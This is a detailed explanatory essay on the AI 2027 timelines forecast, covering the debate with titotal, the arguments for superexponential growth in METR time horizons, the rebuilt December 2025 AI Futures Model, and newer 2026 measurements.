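After going over the history with Lifland, Kokotajlo said this was partly right but understated the role of the modelling. The team had written the scenario and the supporting research side by side for months, revising each in light of the other. His date came first, but a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model had contributed to it. He said they would have rewritten the scenario if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland said the timelines model had received perhaps 5% of the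 effort that went into the scenario, and few of the scenario's many reviewers looked at it. None of them raised the problems that titotal found.

In response to the charge of tuning, Lifland said he had tried not to fit the parameters to his existing beliefs but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. However, he and Kokotajlo had both changed their forecast dates because of the modelling, which wouldn't have happened if the model only reflected their existing beliefs. In 2026, Lifland told Daniel Filan on AXRP that the difficulty of choosing the superexponential's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations.

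These readings conflict less than the argument around them suggests. The check would have failed if it had put the superhuman coder in 2045. But because it was built from the same people's judgements, it was less likely to fail than an independent check. It can show that their beliefs about doubling times, thresholds and research speedups contradict each other, but not that all three are biased in the same direction.

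The blogger dynomight's question changed in a similar way in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*. Dynomight started by looking for the best superexponential curve and the right probability to give it, but ended up asking how much the math contributed compared with thinking hard and making up some numbers.

### The case for an imperfect model

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that everyone makes up numbers, and that it is better to do it openly. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. The student might put a 10% chance on AGI arriving before graduation and decide to go anyway. A student who refuses to consider anything so speculative is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. Since some forecast is unavoidable, Lifland prefers an explicit model with intuitive adjustments to intuition alone.

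He gave other reasons for publishing. A written model lets readers see where a date comes from, gives other forecasters something to improve, and makes predictions about the next year or two that people can check long before the milestone. The critique is good evidence for the second reason, since titotal could find the nine-month bug only because the code was public. The team paid $500 for it.

None of this addresses titotal's worry about readers, though. A guess is easy to recognize when it is stated on its own, but inside a simulation with intervals and thousands of runs, it can persuade readers who can't tell which inputs came from measurements.

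titotal's own advice was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. The forecasters agreed with the advice but thought it too vague to follow. Extreme uncertainty might mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or it might mean taking seriously the AI company researchers who expect it within a few, and the two lead to very different plans. In their view a robust plan has to work if AGI comes soon as well.

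A reader commenting on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* stated titotal's position more precisely. People who refuse to act on a single set of probabilities may want to consider every set they find credible and choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. The six curves could serve as those sets. Someone using this rule would want a career plan that holds up whether a superhuman coder arrives in 2026 or never, and wouldn't need to know how likely each is. The reader accepted some hedging of this kind but still sided with the forecasters on building models, because a model can reduce the number of credible sets. It is doubtful that the AI 2027 model had done this, given how many curves METR's points still allowed.

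In June Lifland considered putting a prominent warning on the forecast. He hesitated because he feared that people unused to such forecasts would conclude it was useless, and admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. By December the forecast carried the warning that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. When the team introduced its next model later that month, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it wrote that neither this model nor any other "should be trusted completely".

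## June to December 2025: whether later doublings should get easier

Curves of several shapes fit METR's measurements, so the case for a superexponential one depends on reasons to expect later doublings to be easier than earlier ones. The April forecast gave its reasons in a few sentences. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland agreed with titotal that this reasoning had been underdeveloped and gave a longer argument. His two main points are that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, and that very long tasks all depend on the same few skills.

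Neither argument involves AI speeding up research. Lifland separates out that effect by measuring progress in effective compute, the training compute that would be needed to match a given AI with a reference year's methods. He now calls *d* the doubling difficulty growth factor. If *d* is 0.9 and the first doubling of the horizon takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, or one order of magnitude, the second takes 0.9 orders of magnitude and the third takes 0.81. This matches the April rule that each doubling takes 10% less time, as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

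### Why the horizon might become infinite

The first argument, from METR's paper, is that time horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point if an AI is ever to achieve at least 80% success on every task that human experts can do. Such an AI's success rate wouldn't fall below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite, but an exponential curve is finite at every date.

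titotal took an infinite horizon to mean completing a task that would take a person forever, and found the idea unreasonable. But it only means that no human task is too long for the AI, which gets more time for longer tasks just as a person would.

Whether an infinite time horizon is plausible depends on what "length" means. METR and Lifland define a task's length as the time it takes people who complete it successfully. Some of Lifland's critics think of length as intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps or subtasks. An infinite horizon makes little sense on that definition, because some problems will have too many steps for any AI. If length means human working time, an AI only has to match people on tasks of every length to have an infinite horizon.

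One reader of METR's paper used chess to show how a measure based on human time can differ from a direct measure of ability. If a chess program were scored by how long a grandmaster has to think to beat it, the score would have climbed steadily until shortly after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and then become infinite, because no amount of thinking would have been enough. A direct measure of how well programs play would show no jump then. Lifland likewise doesn't expect every measure of AI to curve upwards. His best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. He sees the appeal of measuring intrinsic difficulty but hasn't found a precise way to do it, and METR's data use human times anyway.

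Lifland also adds two conditions that METR's paper doesn't have. The AI must finish as quickly as the median person who does similar work at the AI company, and it may use only that person's share of the computing power the company sets aside for automating coding. Longer tasks therefore give the AI more time and more computing power. He sees three possibilities for an AI that is better than people at planning and correcting mistakes:

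| As tasks get longer, the AI's success rate | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Rises | Infinite |
| Falls, but levels off above 80% | Infinite |
| Falls below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks | Finite, but extremely long |

Lifland thinks an infinite horizon is substantially more likely than a finite one, though he doesn't rule out the last row. The April forecast expressed more doubt, saying that the horizon would stay finite as long as success kept falling with task length, as it did for METR's human contractors. That doesn't follow, because a falling curve can level off above 80%, as in the middle row.

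As a test, Lifland imagined a company's own coders working 100 times as fast. If a coder's work always went the same way, the faster version would finish every task in time, and the horizon would be infinite. Real work involves luck, and a coder may start with a bad approach. But the fast coder could make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

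$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

which is above 80% if *p* is at least 1.6%. With coders a million times as fast, a chance of 1.6 in a million is enough. The exercise made Lifland more confident in infinite horizons. It assumes, though, that the attempts are independent and that the coder can tell when one has worked. If more than a fifth of very long tasks need an idea that this coder would never have, extra attempts don't help and the success rate stays below 80%.

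### When people fail too

METR bases its task lengths on successful attempts, which is a problem for tasks that few people can do. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagined tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of them is 3,000 times as likely to succeed as a random person, but its 50% horizon is still under an hour.

A reader of METR's paper made the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved it in about seven years, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. If an AI failed to prove something equally hard, it would be odd to conclude that it can't do what people do in seven years. An AI could be better than any human expert and still have a finite horizon on METR's definition. Lifland prefers to imagine that a typical person for the task would always finish eventually. This avoids the problem in theory, but nobody could time very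 hard tasks that way.

Another approach is to compare the AI's success rate with people's at each task length. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls. Setting the AI's odds equal to people's gives the length at which people overtake the AI:

$$t = h_{\text{AI}}\left(\frac{h_{\text{AI}}}{h_{\text{people}}}\right)^{\beta_{\text{people}}/(\beta_{\text{AI}}-\beta_{\text{people}})}$$

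Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a *β* of 0.5, while the AI's 50% horizon is 3 hours. If the AI's *β* is 1, it does better than people on tasks of up to 6 hours. If its *β* is 0.6, the limit is 96 hours. As its *β* falls toward 0.5, the limit goes to infinity, even though its 50% horizon is still 3 hours.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a comparison of this kind and extends the trend in *β* to estimate when AI's success curve will be as flat as people's. The curves have flattened on average, but the trend is noisy, and across all companies it wasn't statistically significant until Claude Opus 4.5.

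Lifland, too, expects the curves to flatten if he is right about infinite horizons, but in 2026 he said this might not be happening yet. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because failures on very easy tasks also flatten METR's curves.

### An infinite horizon doesn't tell us when the curve bends

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could stay exponential until the horizon is ten years long and only then turn sharply upwards. Lifland calls something like this conceivable but thinks it's unlikely, because success rates, which now fall as tasks get longer, would have to rise very suddenly to above 80% at every length. A gradual change seems more natural, but it could begin when the horizon is 15 minutes or when it is one month. With the April settings, that choice moves the date of a ten-year horizon by more than two years.

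The argument also doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite. Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately choose 2045. Lifland answered that forecasters can't avoid relying on people's intuitions until they agree on which trend to extend and what level of it is enough. If each doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after *T*/(1 − *d*) months, where *T* is the first doubling time. With a *T* of 4.5 months, an infinite horizon in March 2045 requires a *d* of about 0.98. The horizon then reaches ten years in July 2030, less than a year earlier than with exponential growth.

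A reader of METR's paper noticed that the argument also assumes that AGI will arrive. Someone who already expected exponential growth to be enough for AGI would have no reason to move the date earlier. If anything, they should move it later, because AGI would now also require an infinite horizon. In its January 2026 note, METR accepts that growth will eventually be superexponential, but says there is little data on how superexponential it will be.

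Lifland has a fallback argument in case even a vastly superhuman AI has a finite horizon. A forecaster could use something like computing power or revenue to estimate when such an AI will arrive, and then guess its horizon at a million or a billion years. Lifland expects that an exponential curve fitted to past data wouldn't reach that horizon by the estimated date.

But even exponential growth would take a 15-minute time horizon to a million work-years in 33 doublings, by July 2037 with a 4.5-month doubling time or May 2044 with METR's 7 months. It would reach a billion by 2041 or 2050. So the fallback works only for someone who already expects a vastly superhuman AI before those dates.

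### Whether a human career is long enough

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an AI can be superhuman with a finite time horizon. A software engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time writing software, or ten years of uninterrupted work. An AI that succeeds at 80% of ten-year tasks can therefore do whatever one person could do in a career. Its horizon could keep growing to 100 or 1,000 years and still be finite, just as chess programs kept improving after they surpassed every human player.

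Kokotajlo replied with a simple model of how much a person and an AI accomplish in a given time. The AI starts ahead because of everything it already knows, but then makes progress more slowly, and its horizon is the point where the person catches up. Suppose the AI's head start is worth ten hours of human work. If it then makes progress at a fraction *r* of the person's speed, the person catches up after

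$$\frac{10}{1-r}\text{ hours}$$

The horizon is 20 hours if the AI is half as fast as the person, 100 hours at 90% of the person's speed, and 1,000 hours at 99%. If the AI is as fast as the person, the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite.

The commenter objected that progress on a task doesn't follow a straight line, since extra time usually helps less and less until it stops helping. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were an oversimplification, but said the model gives the same qualitative result with curved ones.

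In the model, a finite improvement can make the horizon infinite, but the value of *d* depends on how the AI's speed gap closes over time, which the model doesn't determine. Each doubling of the horizon halves the remaining gap. If the gap shrinks by the same amount every month, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so *d* is 0.5. If the gap instead halves every few months, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential.

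Kokotajlo also agreed that it's reasonable to combine exponential growth with a lower required horizon. The commenter's ten work-years is the same horizon Lifland required in April. The curve beyond ten work-years doesn't affect Lifland's forecast, so an infinite horizon matters only if the curve bends well before that point.

### Skills that long tasks share

Lifland's second argument could explain an earlier bend. Kokotajlo had given a version of it when METR's paper came out. He reasoned that an AI that can only do tasks up to a certain length must lack some skill that longer tasks require. Many skills are needed for one-hour tasks but not for six-minute tasks, while few are needed for ten-day tasks but not for one-day tasks. If AI learns skills at a steady rate, its horizon should double faster and faster.

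Another commenter questioned the steady rate, arguing that AI might learn the skills for longer tasks more slowly because there are fewer examples to learn from and each one involves more material.

In April, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is between five and six doublings, so this roughly matches a *d* of 0.9. But they weren't sure the guess would hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

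By December, Lifland was distinguishing specialised knowledge, which matters most for short tasks, from what he calls long-horizon agency, which long tasks mainly depend on. Long-horizon agency includes making and revising plans, dividing the work into parts, sensing which approaches are promising, and noticing mistakes. A person on a long project uses these skills repeatedly, attempting one part and then moving on, trying again or changing the plan.

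Lifland expects going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks to take less effective compute than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. His reasoning is that the earlier doubling mostly requires an AI to learn many unrelated things, while the later one mostly requires it to get better at planning and correcting mistakes, and any improvement in those skills helps with every long task and with many steps of each. He told Filan that he found this intuition hard to state in a formally sound way.

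In his notes, *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Alignment Research Center researcher Jacob Hilton doubted that there are "meta-skills" that let people do projects of any length. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a chess program that had mastered general skills such as tactics should need fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. One might then expect chess ratings to rise superexponentially.

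Lifland thought this was the wrong comparison because a rating of 3400 is far above the best human's, around 2800. An AI that can do tasks that take people a million years seemed to him only about as good as a top human. He compared raising the time horizon from a million to ten million years with raising a rating from 2799.99 to 2799.991.

titotal's objection concerned how AI learns. An amateur can do a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. There are far fewer tutorials and examples for long jobs, and today's AI depends on huge amounts of training data. Long tasks may therefore share skills and still be harder for AI to learn.

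titotal also asked what would cause the growth near the end of the curve. With the April settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. An AI that succeeds at perhaps 40% of 10,000-year tasks would have a successor five weeks later that succeeds at 80%. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the forecast counts AI's help with research separately. Even an AI 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to do a single 1,000-year task.

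A person on a project that long could also study for another degree, find a mentor and learn from the work. titotal thought the AI equivalent would be training a new model, which takes much longer than five weeks. If the forecasters were picturing AI improving itself this way, they might be counting the research speedup twice.

Lifland's chess comparison answers part of this objection. If a tenfold longer horizon reflects only a tiny gain in ability, it doesn't need a large cause. In Kokotajlo's model, with a head start worth ten hours, the AI's horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years when its speed rises from 99.9995% to 99.99995% of a person's. But this reply works only when the AI is already almost as fast as a person, and the forecast depends on earlier doublings. The April curve takes 37 months to reach a horizon of ten years, including about 24 to reach one 40-hour week. The case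 for easier doublings is weaker at these short horizons, as Lifland himself thinks, and titotal's point about training data applies to all horizons from days to years.

### The recent speedup and the release gap

The April forecast had also cited METR's faster doubling time since 2024, but by December Lifland relied more on the two conceptual arguments. Hilton thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Lifland mostly agreed about the past data, but thought they weren't strong evidence against superexponential growth either.

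In 2026 Lifland told Filan that it would feel "a bit cheating" to point to the past speedup, because his belief in eventual superexponential growth doesn't depend much on it. This is consistent, but it also means a few years of steady exponential growth would be only weak evidence against his belief.

Another of the forecasters' April arguments supported the opposite of what they concluded. They had written that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. For example, OpenAI reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, while xAI released Grok 3 after about a month.

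titotal showed that this makes real progress slower than it looks. If two models come out 12 months apart, but the first waited seven months for release and the second only one, the company finished them 18 months apart. Release dates squeeze 18 months of progress into 12, which could explain part of the recent speedup. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to drop the argument.

### Lifland's estimates of *d*

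Neither conceptual argument gives a value for *d*. Lifland told Filan that he had originally chosen 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the next model, he estimated how hard different doublings would be without checking what *d* his answers implied. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, while comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7.

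At 40 hours to a week and 2,000 to a year, these values mean he thought the step in weeks was about two-thirds as hard as the step in hours, and the step in years about a seventh as hard as the step in weeks. His experience of coding suggested that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. By that standard, a constant *d* of 0.9 makes the early doublings get easier too quickly and the later ones too slowly.

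The table applies each setting to the April doubling time of 4.5 months, starting from a 15-minute horizon and with no research speedup. In the row for his intuitions, the value changes from 0.93 to 0.7 at a horizon of two weeks, which is one doubling from either end of his 1-to-4-week range.

| *d* | Months to 240 hours | Months to 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (April forecast) | 29 | 37 |
| 0.93, then 0.7 (Lifland's intuitions) | 33 | 37 |
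| 0.92 (chosen for the next model) | 32 | 42 |
| 1 (exponential) | 45 | 73 |

For a ten-year horizon, Lifland's intuitions give the same date as his original guess, because the slower early doublings and the faster later ones happen to cancel out. For Jurkovic's 240 hours, his intuitions give a date about four months later than the original guess does. Lifland didn't consider his estimates strong evidence, but he gave them substantial weight because there was so little other evidence.

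He looked for a function that matched his intuitions better, found none as simple, and kept a single *d*, with a median of 0.92. He rejected 0.7 partly because it fits the past badly. With 0.7, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the next one. Extrapolating back from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 then puts GPT-3's 2-second horizon in 1997, 23 years too early. With 0.92, the curve reaches 2 seconds in early 2020, within months of GPT-3's release. But this is evidence against a *d* of 0.7 only at short horizons, and Lifland's estimate of 0.7 was for horizons of weeks to years, where there was no data.

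In December Lifland wrote that, after thinking more about the arguments, he believed he should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than the original 45%. By 2026 he put it at about 90%. That figure includes values of *d* only slightly below 1, so a forecaster can be almost certain that growth is superexponential and still expect nearly the same date as with exponential growth. With a *d* of 0.99 and the April doubling time, for example, the horizon takes 68 months to reach ten years, compared with 73 months if growth is exponential.

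## December 2025: the rebuilt model and what moved its dates

By the end of 2025, Lifland thought superexponential growth was more likely than he had in April, but the dates he forecast were years later. He, Kokotajlo and their colleagues had replaced both April models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It still extends METR's trend to a required horizon, and the trend is still superexponential with Lifland's middle values. The dates moved mostly because the new model differs in how it represents research turning into progress.

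### Which milestone each date refers to

The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. AI Futures Project counts an AI as an automated coder if the company could dismiss its human coders, run the AI on 5% of its computing power, and still get the work done as fast as human coders would without AI. The superhuman coder from April also has to be far faster and more numerous, so it arrives later. The new model gives dates for both.

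| Forecast, December 2025 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's inputs, median of all runs | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| Lifland's inputs, median of all runs | Superhuman coder | About 2032 |
| Lifland's inputs, one run with middle values | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| Lifland's overall forecast | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo's overall forecast | Automated coder | Late 2029 |

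Lifland's overall forecast has an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He added a year and a half to the model's median because he expected it to contain mistakes nobody had found, and because training data might run short. He had made a similar adjustment in April, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thought the later date looked more accurate. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although his intuition favoured something earlier. (By April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

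The April median of August 2027 was for a superhuman coder, so comparing it with late 2030, which is for a different milestone, makes the delay look like about three years. The like-for-like delay is about five years. Newspapers made other mistakes in January 2026. AI Futures Project complained that several had compared 2027, the year its forecasters had thought most likely, with the new model's result at middle values. The newspapers also presented the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but those dates came from Lifland's inputs.

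### From a horizon to an amount of effective compute

The April model extrapolated time horizons over calendar time, while the December model extrapolates them over effective compute. It estimates how much effective compute the leading AI models would have had at each date if only people had done the research, and pairs these estimates with METR's horizons. It then extends the resulting curve to the horizon required for an automated coder, which gives the effective compute such a coder would need. Horizons affect the forecast date only through this requirement.

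The April formula for the total length of *n* doublings still applies, but in orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of months. Lifland's middle values are 0.92 for *d*, 5.5 months for the present doubling time and about 125 years of work for the required horizon. Reaching that horizon from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes would take about 19 doublings. METR has no tasks nearly that long, so the 125 years refers to a hypothetical extension of its test.

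A rough calculation shows how much depends on *d*. Lifland has said that the model treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI released those models 29 months apart, so at that pace a time-horizon doubling that takes 5.5 months needs an increase of about 0.76 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

| *d* | Orders of magnitude beyond GPT-5 | Months at the recent pace | Date |
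|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 7.6 | 55 | March 2030 |
| 1 (exponential) | 14.5 | 105 | May 2034 |

These dates exclude the model's assumptions about future research. But the distance in the second column is the same with or without those assumptions, and *d* nearly doubles it.

Some readers preferred to extrapolate METR's trend over calendar time. One argued that it would probably stay straight until investment stopped or AI was speeding up research enormously, and that Moore's law had tracked time more closely than it tracked semiconductor spending. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment shouldn't alter the trend somewhat if a massive change would break it. Evidence from other technologies does little to settle the question. Nagy and colleagues compared 62 technologies in 2013 and found that cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than time did, because production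 also tends to grow exponentially.

### Slower inputs and harder research

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it can grow through more computing power or better methods. In most of the model's runs, better methods account for more of the growth.

The model assumes that growth in computing power will slow because chip production, energy and investment all have limits. METR approximates this assumption after 2030 with a series in which compute doubles in 2030 and the yearly growth factor then falls steadily to 1.25 by 2058. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 years if compute doubles every year, but more than ten years if it grows by a factor of 1.25. The forecasters also expect the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than they assumed in April.

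A slowdown of this kind can have a large effect even without the rest of the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that growth in computing power has driven METR's trend, and applies OpenAI's projection of its future compute. In one case, an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would predict.

Software efficiency, *S*, follows an equation that economists use for ideas that get harder to find:

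$$\frac{dS}{dt}=R\,S^{\,1-\beta}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=\frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

*R* is the research effort at a given time, and *β* sets how quickly further progress gets harder. The second form gives the growth rate. If research effort doubles once and then stays constant, the growth rate doubles too, but then falls as *S* rises. The April model did not include this decline. The growth rate returns to its old level once *S* has grown by a factor of 2<sup>1/*β*</sup>, which is about 10 if *β* is 0.3 and 2 if *β* is 1. Those two values of *β* are the ends of the range METR uses in a simpler model of its own.

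AI's contribution to *R* begins with coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute increases. The forecasters fix this curve at two points. The first comes from an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, and the second is full automation at the automated coder milestone.

Two further things limit how much research speeds up when coding does. Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so having a hundred times as many helps about as much as having the original number work ten times as fast. Experiments also need computing power as well as code. The forecasters are very uncertain how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times. With Lifland's middle values, AI currently speeds up software research by a factor of only 1.1.

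The rebuilt model has 33 parameters by METR's count, while the larger of the April models has about 14 by titotal's count. AI Futures Project acknowledges that data supports only some of the values; the rest are intuitive guesses.

### Where the five years came from

AI Futures Project compared the models using single runs with Lifland's middle values. The April time-horizon-extension model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. Its middle value for *d* is below 1, which makes growth superexponential, so the closest comparison is with the April model's January 2027 date, almost five years earlier.

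| What changed | Delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before that milestone | About 2 years |
| Updated inputs, mostly for horizon growth | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |

The shift attributed to each change is rounded and would probably differ if the forecasters made the changes in a different order, because each change affects how much the others matter.

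The two-year delay in the first row comes partly from the diminishing returns described above and partly from AI helping less on the way to the milestone in the new model. Lifland had already added the diminishing returns in his May 2025 revision, so that part of the delay was several months old. The interpolation bug accounts for half of the gap between the April speedups and the new model's. The other half exists because the method the forecasters had meant to use was also more optimistic than the new one.

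New measurements account for only 0.6 years of the change, as part of the row for updated inputs. METR's 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's April values implied. The forecasters noted that the 0.6-year figure is one-sided because it leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% result, which METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The remaining change of more than four years comes from changes to the model and revised judgements about its inputs.

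The new median still assumes superexponential growth, and changes to that assumption explain almost none of the delay. Lifland made the growth slightly less superexponential by raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.92, but with the April doubling time and no research speedup, this delays a ten-year horizon by about five months. Even with exponential growth, the old model reached a superhuman coder in September 2028, more than three years earlier than the new model does with superexponential growth.

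### What happens without the bend

The new model still depends heavily on the assumption that time horizons grow superexponentially. When Kokotajlo switched it to a pure exponential and left his other inputs alone, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. He then kept the exponential but used a doubling time of about four months, which matched the pace since companies had begun training heavily with reinforcement learning (rewarding models for successful actions). That moved the date to 2030.

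A fast exponential can therefore have most of the effect of the superexponential curve, at least until 2030. But Kokotajlo doubted that the fast pace would last. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up as well, including some that nobody expects to be superexponential, so he leaned towards a common cause, which was that companies had expanded reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base. They couldn't keep doing so once it took up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but still considered it plausible that the recent speedup was the start of superexponential growth.

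The curve has an even larger effect with Lifland's inputs. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum removed it by setting *d* to 1 on the model's website and got 2042 for the automated coder. Another user got a similar date, January 2040, with a *d* of 0.99. The website was probably still using Lifland's middle values, which would explain why both dates are so much later than Kokotajlo's 2034. Lifland's run reaches the superhuman coder, a harder milestone, in December 2031, so removing the curve seems to delay the forecast by at least ten years.

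The second user also tried a slower doubling time of 9.5 months. With the default *d*, this gave December 2039, almost the same date as a *d* of 0.99. The formula for *n* doublings also gives similar results for the two settings. At the recent pace, getting from GPT-5's horizon to 125 years takes 95 months with the slower doubling time and 96 months with a *d* of 0.99. Very different assumptions about the shape of growth can give the same date because only the total effective compute carries over into the rest of the model.

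The later dates, 2034 and 2042, also go beyond what the forecasters' own rule of thumb supports. The rule is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. METR's trend began in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule supported extending it to around 2031 or 2032.

### Why the curve mattered less in April

Removing the assumed superexponential growth moved Lifland's date by 20 months in the April model and Kokotajlo's by five years in the new one. These figures use different people's inputs and different milestones, but Lifland's date appears to move by ten years or more in the new model, which suggests that the change of model is the main reason for the difference.

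The April speedup hid much of the disagreement between the curves. Choosing an exponential adds a certain amount of research that has to happen before the milestone. How much later the date becomes depends on how fast research is going by then:

$$\text{extra calendar time}=\frac{\text{extra progress, in months at the reference pace}}{\text{average pace, relative to the reference}}$$

With Lifland's April inputs and no speedup, the two curves gave dates 36 months apart. The speedup as coded cut the gap to 19 months, close to the 20 months between the forecasters' own runs. With the corrected speedup, the gap would have been about 24 months. If AI had made research ten times as fast from the beginning, it would have been less than four months.

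The new model loses much of this compression because AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in compute then lengthens the time needed. In the rough calculation for Lifland above, the exponential curve requires another 50 months of progress at today's pace. That progress would take 25 months if AI had doubled the pace by then, or 100 months if slowing inputs had halved it. The extra doublings fall in the 2030s, when compute growth in the model slows every year. A later automated coder also means less help from AI along the way. The S-shaped automation curve stretches to reach full automation at a higher level of effective compute, so AI can do a smaller share of the coding at most levels before that.

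So the correction that did most to lengthen the forecast also made it more sensitive to the curve.

### A different curve may need a different threshold

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that his exponential tests were fair, because he had kept the required horizon fixed. He takes a horizon of length *X* to mean that it is better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than *X* and to hire a person for tasks much longer than *X*. An exponentially growing horizon is finite at every date, so under this definition some tasks would always be long enough to give to a person. But he expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Anyone who shares that expectation and still assumes exponential growth has to define the horizon differently, and a required horizon chosen under the old definition may no longer apply.

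Another option is to keep the hiring rule and let the horizon grow exponentially until it suddenly jumps to infinity. Nobody knows when the jump would happen, so Kokotajlo argued that a forecaster should spread its probability over many dates, which makes the chance of having passed it rise fairly smoothly. Such a forecast could give much earlier dates than exponential growth alone.

With Lifland's values, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth would leave the date unchanged only if the threshold fell from 125 years to about 430 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work. The superexponential path to 125 years takes as much effective compute as ten doublings at today's difficulty. With that amount, an exponential path starting from GPT-5's 26 minutes reaches only about 430 hours.

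Some evidence points towards a lower threshold if growth is exponential. A participant in the discussion of METR's simpler model started from the AI Futures Model's middle estimate that AI made coding 1.6 times as fast at the start of 2026. On a simple view in which the remaining human work sets the pace, this means that AI does 37.5% of the work. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, it is rising steeply. Measured as the logarithm of the odds, the rise is

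$$\ln\frac{0.375}{0.625}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.88\text{ per year}$$

and the participant equated a year of progress with an eightfold longer horizon. Continuing at that rate, AI would do 95% of the work after about four years. From a horizon of half an hour, it would by then have a horizon of roughly 1,800 hours, which is less than a year of work and nowhere near 125 years. The argument rests on two rough estimates of how much AI was helping, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

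Others thought a threshold of 125 years was too high regardless of the growth curve. The METR researcher who built the simpler model called even three years complete overkill for automating enough coding that experiments and the choice of research directions become the limits on progress. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too high and had set his own threshold lower. This disagreement matters little if growth is superexponential. At the recent pace, cutting the threshold from 125 years to ten then brings the forecast forward by five months, compared with 20 months under exponential growth.

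Some reasons for a high threshold remain even without superexponential growth, though. Lifland's April figure of ten years allowed for the differences between METR's tests and real engineering, which exist however the horizon grows. Exponential growth from GPT-5 reaches a ten-year threshold in September 2032, assuming a 5.5-month doubling time and no change in the pace of progress. The dates of 2034 and 2042 come from changing only the curve. Someone who expected exponential growth would probably lower the threshold too, and so get an earlier date.

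## 2026: newer measurements and forecasts that rely less on horizons

METR kept measuring new models through 2026, so the April 2025 curves can be compared with nearly two years of results. The comparison is less conclusive than one might hope, partly because AI improved faster than METR could make longer tasks.

### Running out of tasks

In January, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. The added tasks narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

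In a progress report for February, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) described the new task set as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

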